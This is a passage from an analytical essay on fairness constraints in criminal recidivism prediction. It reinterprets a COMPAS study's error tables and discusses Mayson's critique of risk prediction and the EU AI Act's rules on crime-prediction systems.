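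They next trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on the same data. COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk 2.07 times as often as others, and the model did so 2.66 times as often. They take this as evidence that common models amplify the bias in arrest data. However, the model was trained to reproduce COMPAS ratings, not to predict arrests. Yes-or-no predictions also tend to exaggerate differences, whatever their source. If 60% of people with one kind of record are high risk and 40% of people with another kind are, the most accurate prediction is "high" for everyone in the first group and "low" for everyone in the second.

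Finally, they built a series of models that came progressively closer to demographic parity, and checked the least and most constrained ones against two years of follow-up data. The results are easy to misread because the meaning of "positive" changes from a high-risk prediction early in the article to a low-risk prediction in the conclusion. A "false negative" in the conclusion is therefore a low-risk person wrongly predicted to be high risk.

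Only the later definition fits the error tables. Under the earlier one, 71% of the non-Black defendants and 58% of the Black defendants would have been re-arrested, far above the rates in other analyses of these data. Under the later one, the figures are 29% and 42%, and the overall rate is 35%, close to the 36% that Barenstein found after correcting ProPublica's mistake. Read that way, the tables show:

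| | Black, no constraint | Black, demographic parity | Others, no constraint | Others, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 621 | 621 | 623 | 623 |
| Flagged high risk | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |
| Flagged and re-arrested | 155 | 12 | 55 | 8 |
| Flagged, not re-arrested | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Re-arrested, not flagged | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |

The constrained model equalises flag rates by flagging almost nobody. It wrongly flags 3 people instead of 90, but misses 421 of the 441 people whom police re-arrested. Its predictions match the re-arrest data 66% of the time, down from 74% without the constraint. Predicting that nobody would be re-arrested would match the data 65% of the time.

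The researchers also tried equalised odds, with milder results. The chosen model flagged 219 people instead of 431, and its accuracy on re-arrest barely changed, from 76.5% to 75.9%. It made 102 fewer wrong flags and missed 110 more re-arrests. This is better support for the claim that fairness can come with little loss of accuracy, although the constraint didn't achieve equal error rates on re-arrest. Recall was 49% for Black defendants and 28% for others, probably because the researchers had equalised errors against COMPAS ratings rather than re-arrests. Both accuracy figures are well above the 65% that the article gives as the ceiling for COMPAS, and it doesn't explain the difference.

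The results for Hispanic defendants also need care. Of the 1,244 people in the test, 731 are counted as Hispanic and 621 as Black. These counts add up to more than 1,244, so the groups must overlap, and the "Hispanic" figures most likely combine Black and Hispanic defendants.

Even when read correctly, the tables can't settle the dispute, because the follow-up data are re-arrests. They show how much a constraint reduces accuracy in predicting re-arrest. The claim that this accuracy wasn't worth having rests on other evidence, mainly studies of racial gaps in arrests, the strongest of which concern drugs. If Black and other defendants in the test had re-offended equally often, police would have had to be about 1.5 times as likely to arrest the Black re-offenders to produce the gap in re-arrests. That is plausible for drug possession, but the incident data suggest otherwise for robbery and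 assault.

The constrained model doesn't fit the theory of hidden re-offenders either. If re-arrest data miss more of the offending by non-Black defendants, a repaired model should flag more of them, but this one flagged 9 instead of 82. Flagging fewer people in both groups makes sense if many arrests are wrongful or trivial, or if detention is usually too harsh a response to the risk. These are serious reasons to raise the threshold, but a court could do that without a fairness constraint.

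How judges use a risk score may matter more than the fairness constraint on it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe a study of sentencing in Virginia by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which found that judges relied on the state's risk scores at first, but less over time. Black defendants received sentences 12–24% longer than white defendants with the same score, so a developer could equalise flag rates without equalising sentences.

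### Should some risks not be predicted at all?

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that adjusting the algorithm misses the main problem. All prediction uses the past to guess the future, so in a racially unequal society any method of prediction, whether a formula or a judge's intuition, will carry past inequality forward. Mayson therefore rejects three popular remedies: removing inputs that correlate with race, equalising the outputs, and going back to human judgement.

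Mayson would first have the law specify which risks matter. If only the risk of serious violence can justify detention, a tool that predicts any new arrest measures the wrong risk. Some risks may also be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and Mayson argues that those cannot justify coercion by the state. Where officials can measure a risk reliably, they should respond with support rather than restraint whenever possible. For example, they could offer rides to court, since a wasted ride costs a few dollars, while a missed court date can lead to an arrest warrant and a higher risk score next time.

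One reply to Mayson is that her diagnosis is right but the distortion can be reduced. Deborah Hellman, another legal scholar, argues that US law probably lets a developer use race to decide which other traits an algorithm should rely on. Like any reweighting of past drug arrests, this approach needs an outcome label that measures the risk properly, but the risks Mayson would exclude are the ones that lack such a label.

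Another reply is that judges will predict risk with or without a score, so refusing to build a tool for an unmeasurable risk achieves little if they may still detain people for it. This is a fair objection to banning only the software, but Mayson's principle also bars judges from coercing people on a hunch when the risk can't justify coercion.

Defenders of risk scores also argue that the scores could help defendants. According to Stevenson and Doleac, Virginia's judges would have sent far fewer people to prison if they had followed the algorithm strictly, with only a small rise in recidivism. That is a strong reason to keep a tool that in practice gets people released, but it doesn't justify flags that put people in jail who would otherwise have gone home.

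Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further than Mayson. They say that some data, such as drug arrests, are too skewed to use for predicting recidivism, and that their findings could support ending automated risk assessment in criminal justice. They also quote Stevenson's point that anyone troubled by unequal false positive rates should question restricting liberty on the basis of risk, not only the instruments. The evidence on policing supports Mayson's position for drug and public order offences. The case is weaker for violence, because the label depends less on patrols. The better reason for caution there is that the flags are often wrong.

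European Union law takes a narrower approach. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. Examples in the act's recitals include nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car. Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

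The word "solely" leaves a lot outside the ban. The ban doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, forecasts about places rather than people also generally fall outside it. So police could still use software like PredPol if it doesn't profile individuals.

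Under the EU's AI Act, tools that predict offending or re-offending from more than profiling alone are "high-risk", so developers must document them, test their data for bias and provide for human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A tool that scored defendants on past convictions and pending charges, and left the decision to a judge, would probably come under these duties instead of the act's ban on prediction from profiling alone. The act treats a criminal record as a more objective basis for prediction than an address, even though the length of a person's record depends partly on where they live.
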